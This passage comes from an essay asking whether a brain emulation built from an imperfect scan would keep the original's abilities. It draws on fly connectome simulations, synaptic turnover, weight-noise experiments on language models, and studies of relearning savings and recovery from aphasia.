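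Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, compared nine versions of this circuit's wiring, each with 409 to 434 neurons. Four came from different flies. Each of the other five came from one of those same flies, but with a single step of the reconstruction changed: how the software filtered out weak connections, how much proofreading people had done, or which program detected the synapses. Changing only the synapse detector altered the wiring about 80 per cent as much as the smallest difference between two flies.

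The researchers then built simulated networks using the wiring of each of the four flies. Synapse counts fixed the relative strengths of each neuron's outgoing connections. Training set the remaining values, including a gain for each neuron or each type of neuron. The networks had to remember a heading for 40 time steps after a brief cue. Of 40 networks, 36 learned to do this, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees, compared with an average error of 90 degrees for guessing.

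When the researchers made every weight 1 per cent stronger or weaker, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees. A 2 per cent change raised it to between 20 and 51 degrees.

A simpler circuit shows why such a small change does so much damage. Suppose a loop of neurons stores a number by feeding its activity back to itself. If each pass returns exactly the same activity, the loop can hold any number indefinitely. If the connections are 1 per cent too weak, only 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 per cent, of the activity remains after 40 passes. If they are 1 per cent too strong, the activity grows to 149 per cent of its original level. In the compass, a similar imbalance makes the bump slide to another heading or fade. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem, and it also arises in models of how the brain keeps the eyes still. A circuit that only needs to remember "left" or "right" can avoid it, because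 each of the two states can pull slightly wrong activity back into place.

The 1 per cent test used a shared error, which could be undone by multiplying all the weights by a single gain. An experiment by Yad and Nabila is a better guide to scanning errors. They trained a network on one fly's wiring, then ran it on another fly's wiring after matching up the neurons. The median errors were between 82 and 92 degrees, about as bad as guessing. Choosing the best single gain for all the weights barely helped, lowering the median error from 87 to 83 degrees in the networks they tried it on.

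The researchers had more success when they refitted about 30 gains, one per cell type. They did this mainly with networks they had trained with noise to make them less fragile.

| What differs between the two versions | Error before refitting | Error after refitting | Networks with errors below 30° after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of weak connections (same fly) | 45° | 8° | 92% |
| Synapse detector (same fly) | 83° | 61° | 33% |
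| Fly | 88° | 57° | 21% |

The synapse detector result is the most worrying for emulation. Both versions came from the same images of one brain, but the software detected different synapses in each. A copy would have a similar problem, because the original's cells had adapted to its real synapses and the copy's synapses would be slightly different. Recalibrating about 30 gains usually failed to fix this.

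However, all four flies' wiring supported an accurate compass when the researchers trained a network with that wiring from scratch. A circuit can therefore work despite errors in its reconstruction if someone can retrain it. Engineers could retrain a fly's compass because they know what a compass should do, but they couldn't retrain an emulation to recall the name of the original person's cousin unless they already knew the name.

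There are also good reasons to expect a real compass to be sturdier than these models. The researchers had no measurements of the flies' synaptic weights. They trained the gains to make the compass accurate, and ordinary training did not discourage solutions that a small change would ruin. Adding noise during training produced sturdier but less precise networks. As the noise increased, the median error on a network's own wiring rose from 0.6 to 21 degrees, while the error after weakening every weight by 5 per cent fell from 67 to 22 degrees.

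Real flies seem to manage with an imprecise compass that they keep correcting. In recordings from 15 flies, the mismatch between the bump and the fly's true heading grew much faster in darkness than beside a bright landmark. After 40 seconds, the mean squared change in the mismatch was about eight times as large in darkness. A copy with a slightly faulty compass might find its way in daylight but get lost in the dark. The compass is mostly innate, so this study is only indirect evidence about learned abilities. It suggests that a copy would have more trouble holding a quantity steady than choosing between words.

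### Skills that outlast their synapses

Living brains can't depend on every weight staying within 1 per cent of its present value, because their synapses change by much more than that. *Synaptic Tenacity or Lack Thereof* (2018), a review by Ziv and Brenner, finds that synapses change spontaneously "to a fairly large extent". If a memory is a pattern of connections, it should last only as long as the pattern. Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein (2017), in *Intrinsic volatility of synaptic connections*, call spontaneous change a fundamental challenge to the theory that synaptic connections store memories.

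In *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, Raman and O'Leary (2021) collected measurements of how much synapses change when animals aren't learning anything in particular. In the auditory cortex of adult mice, more than 70 per cent of dendritic spines changed size by more than half within 20 days. In the hippocampus, about 40 per cent of spines turned over in four days. The part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers is more stable, and about 74 per cent of its spines lasted 18 months. Even those spines changed in diameter by more than 25 per cent on average.

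Learning explains only part of the change in synapses. When researchers silenced neurons or blocked the known mechanisms of learning, the rate of change fell by half at most. *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process* reports that the overall distribution of synapse sizes stays stable for days while individual synapses grow and shrink. Natural turnover therefore resembles independent errors in each synapse's weight more than errors shared across synapses.

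The activity of neurons changes too, even when an animal's behaviour does not. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a well-known experiment on mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Over the following weeks, neurons in their parietal cortex gradually began to respond to different places in the maze. Software trained to interpret the neurons' activity on one day did steadily worse on later days.

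Over three weeks, most spines in a mouse's auditory cortex change by about as much as the error a good scan would make in measuring a synapse. Mice keep at least some of what they have learned through these changes, so an emulated brain might also keep at least some of its learned abilities despite scanning errors of that size.

The weakness in this argument is that a living brain can make repairs as it runs. Raman and O'Leary propose that brains constantly adjust some synapses to make up for random changes in others, finding new weights that do the same job rather than restoring the old ones. In a simulated network with steady random changes, performance was best when the corrections were smaller than the random changes. They also found mathematically that the best rate of correction is generally no higher than the rate of random change. This fits the finding that at least half of the change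 in real synapses is unrelated to learning.

A scan would introduce several weeks' worth of random change at once, with no corrections along the way. If the programmers froze the copy's weights, the copy couldn't correct the errors afterward either. A copy with working learning rules might repair some of the damage, but it would need something to indicate what was right. In a living brain, an intact region may help restore a damaged memory by replaying it. But if the scan had introduced errors everywhere, the copy's replay would contain errors too.

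Still, natural turnover shows that many sets of weights can support the same ability. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* describes several theories of how memories last. In one, a memory is held by a group of neurons, whose exact connections don't matter as long as activity spreads easily within the group. Independent errors would do little harm to such a memory, because they would average out across the group. Another theory relies on a core of stable synapses, though according to the review this isn't enough to explain everything. Stronger synapses, which sit on larger spines, last longer, so turnover spares them more than scanning errors would.

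Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, suggest that drift may even make memories sturdier. They simulated a network that wandered at random among sets of weights that all produced the same behaviour. Many of its neurons tended to become either inactive or stuck firing at their maximum rate. A small change in the input to such a neuron has no effect, so the behaviour became less sensitive to weight errors. These neurons also made learning harder, because they provided little information about how to improve the network. If brains work this way, a copy might keep the original's old memories better than recent ones of the same kind, which would have had less time to become sturdy.

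Drift in neural activity is weaker evidence than turnover in synapses. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) shows that much of this drift could come from changes in how easily neurons fire, with no change in synaptic weights. In that case, stable behaviour during drift would be little evidence of how well a brain tolerates wrong weights.

Drift would also make it harder to calibrate a copy against recordings of the original. The neurons in a good scan would still match one another because they were all captured at the same moment, but a recording made years earlier might show the same person thinking the same thought with different neurons. Adjusting the copy to fit that recording could make the copy worse. Engineers might do better by comparing the relationships between activity patterns. According to *Coordinated Representational Drift Across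 the Mouse Cortex*, earlier work found that these relationships can survive within a brain region while the responses of individual neurons change.

### Does noise make an exact copy impossible?

Even with constant weights, a brain would not respond in exactly the same way twice. Shores (2011) accepts that a mind could run on a computer, but argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that the kind of randomness in the brain may prevent anyone from making a complete copy of a particular person.

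Shores cites findings that neural activity contains "pink" noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. He connects this with what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called wild randomness, in which extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve would predict and one event can affect others long afterwards. Shores thinks such noise might be hard to simulate. Even if a simulation succeeded, he adds, the noise could make the copy's thoughts "veer off wildly" from the original's.

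He compares this with copying a slot machine. If the copy produced the same results as the original in the same order, a gambler could use it to predict the original's next result. A copy that produced its own random results would be as unpredictable as the original but behave differently on any given day.

The slot machine that produces its own random results still pays out at the same odds, and that kind of match is enough for a copy to keep the original's abilities. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, a copy only has to do something the original might equally well have done. Shores's argument is stronger as a point about identity, since two people who start out the same could become quite different.

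The noise itself is probably not a serious obstacle. Programmers can approximate pink noise by adding random fluctuations of different speeds, and they can include rare large jumps. The jumps in a real brain have limits, because a neuron can only fire so fast. Shores also suggests that analogue noise may help a brain learn in ways that digital noise can't, because analogue values have no gaps between them. But an ordinary computer can distinguish values that differ by less than one part in a million, whereas two synapses with the same history differ in size by about 10 per cent. It is hard to see how the brain could use differences that its own noise would hide.

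Noise also averages out over time, whereas errors in the weights persist. Someone who can't think of a word often remembers it a minute later, but a copy with the wrong weights might fail on the same word every time.

### Language models with wrong weights

Engineers have studied fixed errors of this kind in artificial networks because some experimental chips store weights as physical quantities that they cannot set exactly. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave each weight in the main layers of several language models an independent relative error that stayed the same throughout a test, as in the calculation for a single neuron.

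Llama-3, a model with 8 billion weights, went from solving 75 per cent of school-level maths problems to solving 51 per cent when the typical error was 15 per cent. In this test, the chips did part of the calculation and conventional computers did the rest. The researchers provisionally estimate that errors of about 3 per cent would be enough to lower Llama-3's score by a fiftieth.

If all the inputs to a layer 4,096 units wide pushed the sum in the same direction, a 15 per cent error would average out to about 0.2 per cent. The relative error is larger in a language model because its weights are both positive and negative, so the sums partly cancel, as they do in the balanced neuron. Llama-3 also has 32 layers, so errors in one layer affect the next.

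How much error a model can tolerate also depends on how it writes. Llama-3 produces an answer piece by piece and can't go back, so one wrong word can spoil everything that follows. The researchers also tested LLaDA, a model of similar size that begins with a blanked-out answer and fills it in over many rounds, usually taking the parts it is surest of first. With the same 15 per cent error, its score fell only from 70 to 63 per cent. With 512 rounds instead of 256, it lost 4 per cent of its error-free score.

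Feng and colleagues checked whether the extra rounds helped by averaging out the errors. This did not seem to be the reason, because drawing new random errors for each round gave no consistent advantage. Delaying decisions until more of the answer was in place did help. This gives some hope for a copied person, who could pause, notice a mistake and try again. Pausing and retrying would not make her weights more accurate, but she might do better on slow work she could check than in a fast conversation.

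This would help only up to a point. When the researchers simulated errors of up to 30 per cent, both kinds of model got worse. At 30 per cent, the models that write piece by piece scored 20 to 45 percentage points below the others on all eight tests.

*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) found that correcting a model can recover much of the accuracy it loses to noise. Unmodified language models on two types of noisy chip did little better than guessing in most settings. A correction method that needed no retraining improved their scores by 28 percentage points on average. When the chips' outputs were read precisely enough, two larger models came within 4 points of their normal accuracy, while smaller ones remained further behind. This is encouraging for recalibration, and for brains, which are much larger than any of these models. But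 emulators would lack chip engineers' knowledge of what every weight should have been.

Random errors in a model's weights can impair an ability without eliminating it. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested a model that names objects in pictures. They added random errors at least about as large as the weights to some or all of the units in one of its 40 layers. The mildest disturbances lowered the share of correct names by 5 to 10 percentage points. The most severe left only 10 to 25 per cent correct, and the model mostly gave no answer or produced nonsense words.

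The researchers compared the model with 88 people who had aphasia, a loss of language, after a stroke. Pictures that led patients to say a word with a related meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", tended to cause the same type of error in the model. This was also true of most other types of error, though the correlations were modest (0.32 to 0.50). It was not true when patients said a similar-sounding word, such as "mat" for "cat", probably because the model has no system for producing speech sounds.

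With wrong weights, the model became an impaired version of a trained model rather than returning to the start of its training. This fits the prediction that a badly scanned adult would resemble a patient more than a child. However, the experiment left the other 39 layers intact, so it is more like a local injury than errors throughout a brain.

### Why rounding is an easier test

Rounding does much less damage to language models. Engineers routinely round a finished model's weights to as few as 16 levels, or four bits per weight, and the model usually loses little accuracy. Bartol and colleagues found about 26 distinguishable sizes of synapse, so it might seem that a scan could measure weights very coarsely and still produce a good copy.

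Rounding weights to 16 levels changes them much less than measuring them with a 50 per cent error. If the levels run from −7 to 8 and a typical weight has a size of 2.5, rounding moves a weight by half a step at most and by a quarter of a step on average, a tenth of the typical weight. A 50 per cent error would move the same weight by about 1.25 steps. The difference is greater for strong connections. Rounding would turn a weight of 6.8 into 7, whereas a scan with a 50 per cent error could easily record it as 4.5 or 10.

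Engineers also choose the levels to suit the model. They often divide the weights into small groups, give each group its own scale and keep the most important weights more precise. Some methods adjust the remaining weights after each rounding so that the errors offset one another. All of this requires knowing the finished model's exact weights, which an emulation would have to get from a scan.

When rounding or noise damages a language model too much, engineers can train it further on text similar to its original training data. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) notes that limited precision and a limited number of weight levels can make language models less accurate on analogue chips, and that retraining with these limits in mind can recover some of the accuracy. An emulated brain could likewise practise French from a textbook, but no textbook would contain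 its memories, and nobody could give it the original's childhood again.

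## What happens when real wiring is run with guessed strengths

Fruit flies allow a more direct test than language models do. Several teams have run the fly's wiring diagram with guessed synaptic weights, and their simulations are the closest anyone has come to running an imperfect copy of a brain.

### From a wiring diagram to a running model

Much of this work starts from the model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They simulated about 127,000 neurons from the map of a female fly's brain and filled in what the map lacks with simple assumptions. In the model, a connection with ten synapses has twice the effect of one with five. Each neuron excites or inhibits its targets according to the transmitter it releases, which separate software had predicted from the microscope images. The neurons are otherwise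 identical.

Each neuron has a voltage *v*, which rests at −52 millivolts, and a synaptic input *g*, which fades within milliseconds:

20 ms × dv/dt = −52 mV − v + g

5 ms × dg/dt = −g

When a neuron fires, it changes the *g* of each target by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards if the neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. A target fires and resets when its voltage passes −45 millivolts. A single spike through ten synapses raises the target's voltage by only about 0.4 millivolts, so one spike would need about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Unlike in a living brain, no neuron in the model fires without input from outside.

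The 0.275 was the only number the researchers tuned. They stimulated the neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. It responded in all 100 runs with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths. The strengths therefore matter, but for this reflex, counting synapses gave good enough estimates.

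The team also tested the model's predictions on living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, though predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87 per cent. Across all 164 predictions tested, the model was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent if this experiment is excluded.

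Other results are harder to put down to luck. The model predicted that a poorly understood class of taste neuron would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong enough, and flies behaved this way. The model did worse with inhibitory neurons, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent changes nothing. It was also wrong about a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

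### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for it on the company's behalf. As Троицкий вариант — Наука points out, this figure comes from the 164 predictions in Shiu's paper. Those predictions concerned feeding and antennal grooming in a model without a body, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

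Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The engineers joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body that also already existed, and they kept the weights frozen. A few of the neurons that carry signals out of the brain control the body. Two types steer, another sets the walking speed and another starts grooming. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body, and software trained to imitate real flies turns the commands into leg movements. They call the visual signals "decorative" because these hardly influence what the fly does.

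A trained controller can make almost any simulated brain appear to work. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made this point in *The digital sphinx* by attaching a simulated roundworm nervous system to a virtual fly. They trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked realistically, although the worm has only about 300 neurons and no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network might also walk if it were connected to the body the way Eon connected its model. Philip Shiu, who now works for Eon, concedes in the same article that its fly is "not a full blown copy". Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed definitions and tests of success.

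Eon's fly is therefore weak evidence about copying. To find out what the wiring contributes, researchers need to run real and scrambled wiring in the same body, with no trained software between the wiring and the body.

### Running a whole fly without training it

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They kept all of Shiu's numbers unchanged but used a newer map, which covers the brain and nerve cord of one adult female and includes 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses.

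Before adding a body, they tested 15 pathways whose functions biologists already knew, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. To pass, a pathway also had to stop working in a rewired network, where each neuron kept its number of connections but had random partners. Seven of the 15 passed. Sugar activated the feeding motor neuron, bitter tastes suppressed it, looming objects activated the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off, and a grooming command activated the front legs. Signals generally got through if a pathway supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input.

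Four pathways failed and four only partly worked. The take-off neuron, for example, did not activate the motor neuron that should make the fly jump. In a real fly, electrical synapses also join these two cells, but the map doesn't include them. When the researchers added a connection equivalent to 104 ordinary synapses on each side, the signal passed.

One of the steering neurons met the criterion but turned the virtual body the wrong way. It increased activity in the legs on its own side, which turned the body away from that side, whereas real flies turn towards it. In a walking fly, this neuron shortens the strides on its own side, but the simulated network started out silent, so there was no activity to reduce. When the researchers added weak background activity to every neuron, the steering neuron did reduce leg activity on its own side, though by slightly less than the test required.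 But the same background activity weakened the sugar response so much that it no longer passed.

The researchers then gave the network a body and placed it in nine arenas with 32 sources of food odour behind walls. They simulated 20 flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions.

| Simulated fly | Average number of sources reached | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
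| Rewired | 5.80 | 18% |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 | 7% |

The mushroom body is the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells. Its output neurons promote either approach or avoidance, and the balance between them was the simulated brain's main contribution to finding food. A hand-written rule, rather than the network, chose which way to turn. It compared the smell on the fly's left and right, then turned the fly towards the stronger side if the balance favoured approach and away from it if the balance favoured avoidance. Another fixed program produced the walking movements.

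With the real wiring, the output neurons fired about 154 times per step in every run, so they supplied a nearly constant signal to approach, which a constant could replace. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies with a disconnected mushroom body found none. When the researchers fixed the balance at a suitable positive number, the same flies found all three, and rewired flies found 2.55 on average. The 95 per cent result is therefore good evidence that the real wiring produces an approach signal with guessed weights, but much weaker evidence that it can navigate.

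The model also withstood scattered damage. When the researchers removed a random 20 per cent of its neurons, the fly still found an average of 2.5 of the three sources. But when they removed only the 1 per cent of neurons with the most synapses, the fly could hardly walk, so it found none. A copied brain might therefore work far better if the tracing software misses cells at random than if it misses a few of the most connected ones.

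### Too many smell cells

The model's most serious fault was how it represented smells. In a living fly, a smell activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's most numerous neurons, and different smells activate different sets. In the model, a smell activated 68 per cent of them, and two unrelated smells shared 90 per cent of their most active cells. Once activity had started, two-thirds of the Kenyon cells kept firing even without a smell.

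Minnick and colleagues traced this to a loop between two groups of neurons that process smell signals before they reach the mushroom body. In real flies, the excitatory neurons in this loop work at least partly through electrical synapses. The model had no electrical synapses and treated every chemical synapse as full-strength excitation, so the two groups kept each other firing.

The researchers repaired the fault by multiplying the output of 105 excitatory neurons by a single factor, 0.15, which lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to about 6 per cent. They chose this factor using a rule they had fixed in advance from measurements in other flies. Correcting individual cells helped less. The software had labelled two large inhibitory neurons, which normally keep Kenyon cells quiet, as excitatory, but correcting that mistake alone only lowered the share to 42 per cent.

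Recalibration clearly removed a shared error here, but it doesn't guarantee that the right cells are active. When a fly learns to avoid a smell, the memory depends on which Kenyon cells respond to that smell, and the researchers had no recordings from the scanned fly to compare with the model.

### Teaching the copy something new

Minnick and colleagues next gave the model a learning rule. In flies, a punishment signal carried by dopamine weakens the synapses between active Kenyon cells and the output neurons that promote approach. The researchers imitated this by subtracting a small amount from each of 8,377 connections while a punishment signal was on:

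change in weight = −η × (recent Kenyon cell spikes) × (output neuron spikes)

As in Oja's rule, η sets the speed of learning. After one training session, the balance of the output neurons became negative and the fly turned away from the smell. To check whether the flies had learned about the smell, the researchers also punished some flies when no smell was present.

| Model | Reached the food without training | After punishment with the smell | After punishment without the smell |
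|---|---|---|---|
| Original strengths | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| One class of synapse scaled to 0.15 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the original strengths, the fly learned to avoid the smell even if it had never encountered the smell during punishment. Its Kenyon cells fired all the time, so punishment weakened their synapses whatever the fly was smelling. After recalibration, the fly avoided the smell only if punishment had accompanied it. In tests of the recalibrated network outside the body, the effect spread strongly to similar smells but only slightly to very different ones, as it does in real flies.

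So a model with guessed weights can learn something new if it has a suitable learning rule. A crude test of behaviour would not have revealed the original fault, because both versions of the trained fly avoided the smell.

None of this tests whether the model kept anything that the scanned fly had learned. Feeding, escape and grooming are mostly innate, and the learned avoidance was new. The map is also poorly suited to finding old memories of smells. A synapse that learning had weakened but not removed would still count as one synapse and have the same weight as before. Learning changes the output synapses of Kenyon cells, and the software detected only about a fifth as many of these per cell as an earlier map of another fly has.

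### Is the comparison with scrambled wiring fair?

Modellers often adjust unmeasured settings until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for scrambled wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, examines how much this favours the real wiring. Suppose two wirings are equally good on average, but a modeller keeps only the settings where the first scores well. The first will seem better, just as one of two equally able students will seem better if we count only the exams she passed.

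If the scores follow a bell curve, the average size of this false advantage is:

σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

Here σ is how widely scores vary, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ grows as the modeller keeps a smaller share of the settings. If σ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, keeping the best half of the settings creates a false advantage of 0.04, and keeping the best tenth about 0.09. To check this, Liu labelled one scrambled network "real" and compared it with others scrambled in the same way. The labelled network seemed better by about 0.02 in a model of the mushroom body and by as much as 0.18 in a model of the fly's compass.

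Liu then compared real and scrambled wiring in the mushroom body under three kinds of tuning. The model had to learn whether each of 60 smells was good or bad. The table shows how much more accurately it remembered them with real wiring than with scrambled wiring.

| Feature of the real wiring | Settings tuned for the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Each tuned within limits set by biology |
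|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Kenyon cells' connections to output neurons | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The first advantage survived every kind of tuning. So did the compass's advantage over scrambled wiring. The real compass kept track of a heading in 42 per cent of the 400 settings that Liu tried, while fully rewired versions never did. (Liu notes that scrambled compass wiring can hold a heading if training gives each neuron its own gain, as the earlier compass study found.)

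The second advantage reversed because of one unmeasured number, the share of active Kenyon cells that are of the α′β′ type. This is one of three main types and makes up 18 per cent of all Kenyon cells. The real wiring did better when its share of the active cells was low and worse when it was high. Tuning the model until it learned therefore favoured settings with few active α′β′ cells.

Real flies seem to have many active α′β′ cells. In imaging experiments that Liu cites, a typical smell activates about 30 per cent of the α′β′ cells, 10 per cent of the second type and 7 per cent of the third. With the number of cells of each type in the map, that comes to about 275, 177 and 174 active cells, so α′β′ cells make up 44 per cent of the total. Liu tried 120 settings around this value. The model with real wiring learned the task in only one of them, and its memory was close to chance. Versions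 with scrambled connections learned it in about 30 per cent of the settings.

Real flies learn with this wiring, so the fault is probably in the model. Liu suggests that the model may lack some mechanism, such as inhibition that differs between the cell types, or that it may decode the output of the α′β′ cells incorrectly. If a human copy had a similar fault, engineers who recalibrated it until it could learn might settle on activity that the original brain never had, and the copy's success would hide whatever was still missing.

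A related problem appeared when Liu took models of the fly's visual system, extensively trained to detect motion, and reversed the direction of every connection's offset in space. This amounts to rotating the network by half a turn, so it can work almost as well as before if the software that reads its output accounts for the rotation. With the old readout, though, its error rose from 5.25 to 7.01, worse than the 5.77 it would have got by always reporting no motion. A scrambled network scored 5.74. An observer would have ranked the nearly intact network below the scrambled one because of how it was connected to the outside. The copied pianist with fingers of the wrong length might be misjudged in the same way.

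Some of Liu's criticism applies to Minnick's comparison. Shiu had chosen 0.275 millivolts per synapse because it made the real sugar pathway work. Minnick and colleagues also scaled the balance between approach and avoidance to give the intact network a value of about 1.4. On the same scale, the rewired network had a value of 0.11. Flies with a disconnected mushroom body could find all the food when the researchers fixed the balance at 0.7, so the rewired network might have done much better with a scale set for it. The gap between 95 and 18 per cent probably overstates the advantage of the real wiring.

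### Human wiring, region by region

For a whole human brain, modellers have only MRI scans, which estimate how strongly regions connect. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, used such scans to build networks of 83 regions for adults and 90 for newborns, with each region as a single unit. They kept the connections fixed and trained only a simple readout to predict the output of a mathematical system from a stream of numbers.

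Adult networks did better than rewired versions of themselves, as earlier studies had found. But rewiring changes both which regions connect and which connections are strong. Bertamini and colleagues separated these effects in 200 adults and found that the placement of strong and weak connections accounted for 28 to 75 per cent of the advantage, depending on the rewiring method. Strengths matter even at this coarse scale, although the study can't show whether experience or development put the strong connections where they are.

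The researchers also tested networks from 524 babies born between 23 and 42 weeks of pregnancy. With the effect of strengths removed, the babies' wiring performed an average of 2.3 standard deviations better than rewired versions, and the length of the pregnancy made almost no difference. This fits the idea that a newborn's brain already has a useful layout. But all the babies were scanned at the equivalent of 37 weeks of pregnancy or later, so those born early had already spent weeks outside the womb.

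An artificial "small-world" network, in which most units connect to their neighbours and a few have long-range links, did about as well as the real wiring or better, so the useful layout wasn't special to brains. In a check on five newborns, the real wiring's advantage over one kind of rewiring nearly disappeared when the readout could no longer rely on very faint signals. Each unit stands for many millions of neurons, so even a perfect score would not show whether a copy could remember a word or a face.

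### What this means for an imperfect human copy

Fly feeding and escape pathways work in simulation with weights that nobody measured, so a human copy might also keep its breathing and reflexes. But estimating weights by counting synapses would probably work less well in people. Important fly pathways often involve dozens or hundreds of synapses, whereas the ten connected pairs of mouse neurons that Schuhknecht measured had only 16 synapses in total. With so few synapses per connection, the count is a poor guide to which connections are strong, and modellers would have to rely on synapse size and molecular labels.

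Minnick's recalibrated fly is also the closest anyone has come to building an untrained learner. It has innate responses and can learn to avoid a smell. But it still has an adult's wiring, and the researchers supplied the learning rule, the punishment signal and the choice of which synapses could change. Liu's model shows that such a learner can stop learning when just one setting is changed to a more realistic value.

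Before recalibration, the same fly seemed impaired rather than undeveloped. It could taste sugar but couldn't jump, one of its steering neurons turned it the wrong way, and its smell cells fired when there was nothing to smell.

Sandberg and Bostrom's test on a trained animal would be more informative with two groups of flies. Researchers would train each group to avoid a different smell, scan one brain from each group, and run both maps with the same settings. If each model avoided the smell its own fly had learned to avoid, the models would have kept some of the learning despite the guessed strengths. If both models behaved alike, the scans would have produced working models but lost the difference in what the two flies had learned.

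## Whether a damaged network relearns faster than a new one learns

Suppose neither simulated fly avoided the smell its original had learned to avoid. Researchers could then train each one on both smells and see whether it learned faster with the one its original had been trained on. If it did, part of the old learning had survived the scan.

The size of this advantage, called savings, determines how long a human copy would take to retrain. The table gives savings as a share of the original practice, for a skill that took the original person ten years to learn.

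| Savings | Time to regain the skill |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8 years |
| 90% | 1 year |
| 99% | 5 weeks |
| 99.9% | 4 days |

### How psychologists measure savings

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885. If someone needs a time *L* to learn a list and a time *Lₜ* to relearn it after a delay *t*, the savings are:

Q = (L − Lₜ) / L

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus' experiment, as two German psychologists, Mack and Seitz, had done earlier. Dros spent 70 hours memorising nonsense syllables in rows of 13. He needed about 31 repetitions to learn a row and 21 to relearn it a day later, a saving of 32 per cent.

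| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Dros's last figure may be too low, because he learned more slowly as the months went by. Correcting for this raises it to 14 per cent.

The small saving of 20 per cent on nonsense syllables is a poor guide to how much time a copied pianist would save in relearning the piano. Dros stopped practising each row as soon as he had recited it correctly once, whereas people practise their language and their job for decades. Extra practice makes a large difference. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which Ebbinghaus varied how long he practised. Lists that he had never seen took him 1,270 seconds to learn. If he had repeated them 32 times the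 day before, roughly enough to learn them, he needed 863 seconds. After 64 repetitions he needed 454. The second 32 repetitions saved as much time as the first 32, although he already knew the lists by then.

Measuring savings in a copy would also require a fair comparison. An adult copy might learn the piano faster than a six-year-old simply because it understood the teacher. A fairer test would be to teach the copy a language the original spoke and an equally difficult one she didn't, then compare how quickly it learned each.

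Old learning can leave traces that show up only when relearning is compared with first-time learning. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* describes English-speaking students of Hindi who had heard the language as infants but not since. They could tell Hindi consonants apart better than their classmates. But the effect isn't reliable. The same article cites a study of students adopted from Korea who, after about two years of Korean lessons, were no better at hearing the language's sounds than other students.

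### What comes back after a brain injury

Brain injuries are a closer comparison for a bad scan than forgetting a list, which leaves the rest of the brain as it was. *Improving Production of Treated and Untreated Verbs in Aphasia* cites figures showing that aphasia clears up early in 38 per cent of stroke patients, but that 43 per cent still have it after 18 months. Some of the early improvement probably isn't relearning, since swelling goes down and surviving tissue starts working again. Brady (2021) notes in *Predictors of Poststroke Aphasia Recovery* that spontaneous recovery seems limited after the first year, though therapy may still help.

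Language therapy can work quickly. Carbonero Sancho, Saiz-Vázquez and colleagues (2026) found in *Therapy dose, recovery phase, and patient factors influencing language outcomes* that patients in Spanish rehabilitation centres improved with at least 20 hours of therapy over eight weeks, and that those who had more therapy tended to gain more. A child takes years to learn to talk, so patients who improved this quickly were clearly not starting from nothing. However, people with recent strokes gained more than people with old ones, and some of those with recent strokes would have improved without therapy.

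People who seem to have recovered their language after a stroke may still have some difficulty with it. Marte, Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Subtle language deficits in WAB-recovered patients at 12 months after left-hemisphere stroke*, tested 67 patients a year after their strokes. Twenty-two still had aphasia by the standard test. Of the 45 who passed it, 18 did poorly when they had to name less common things or describe a picture. A copy could likewise pass a routine language test and still have trouble finding words.

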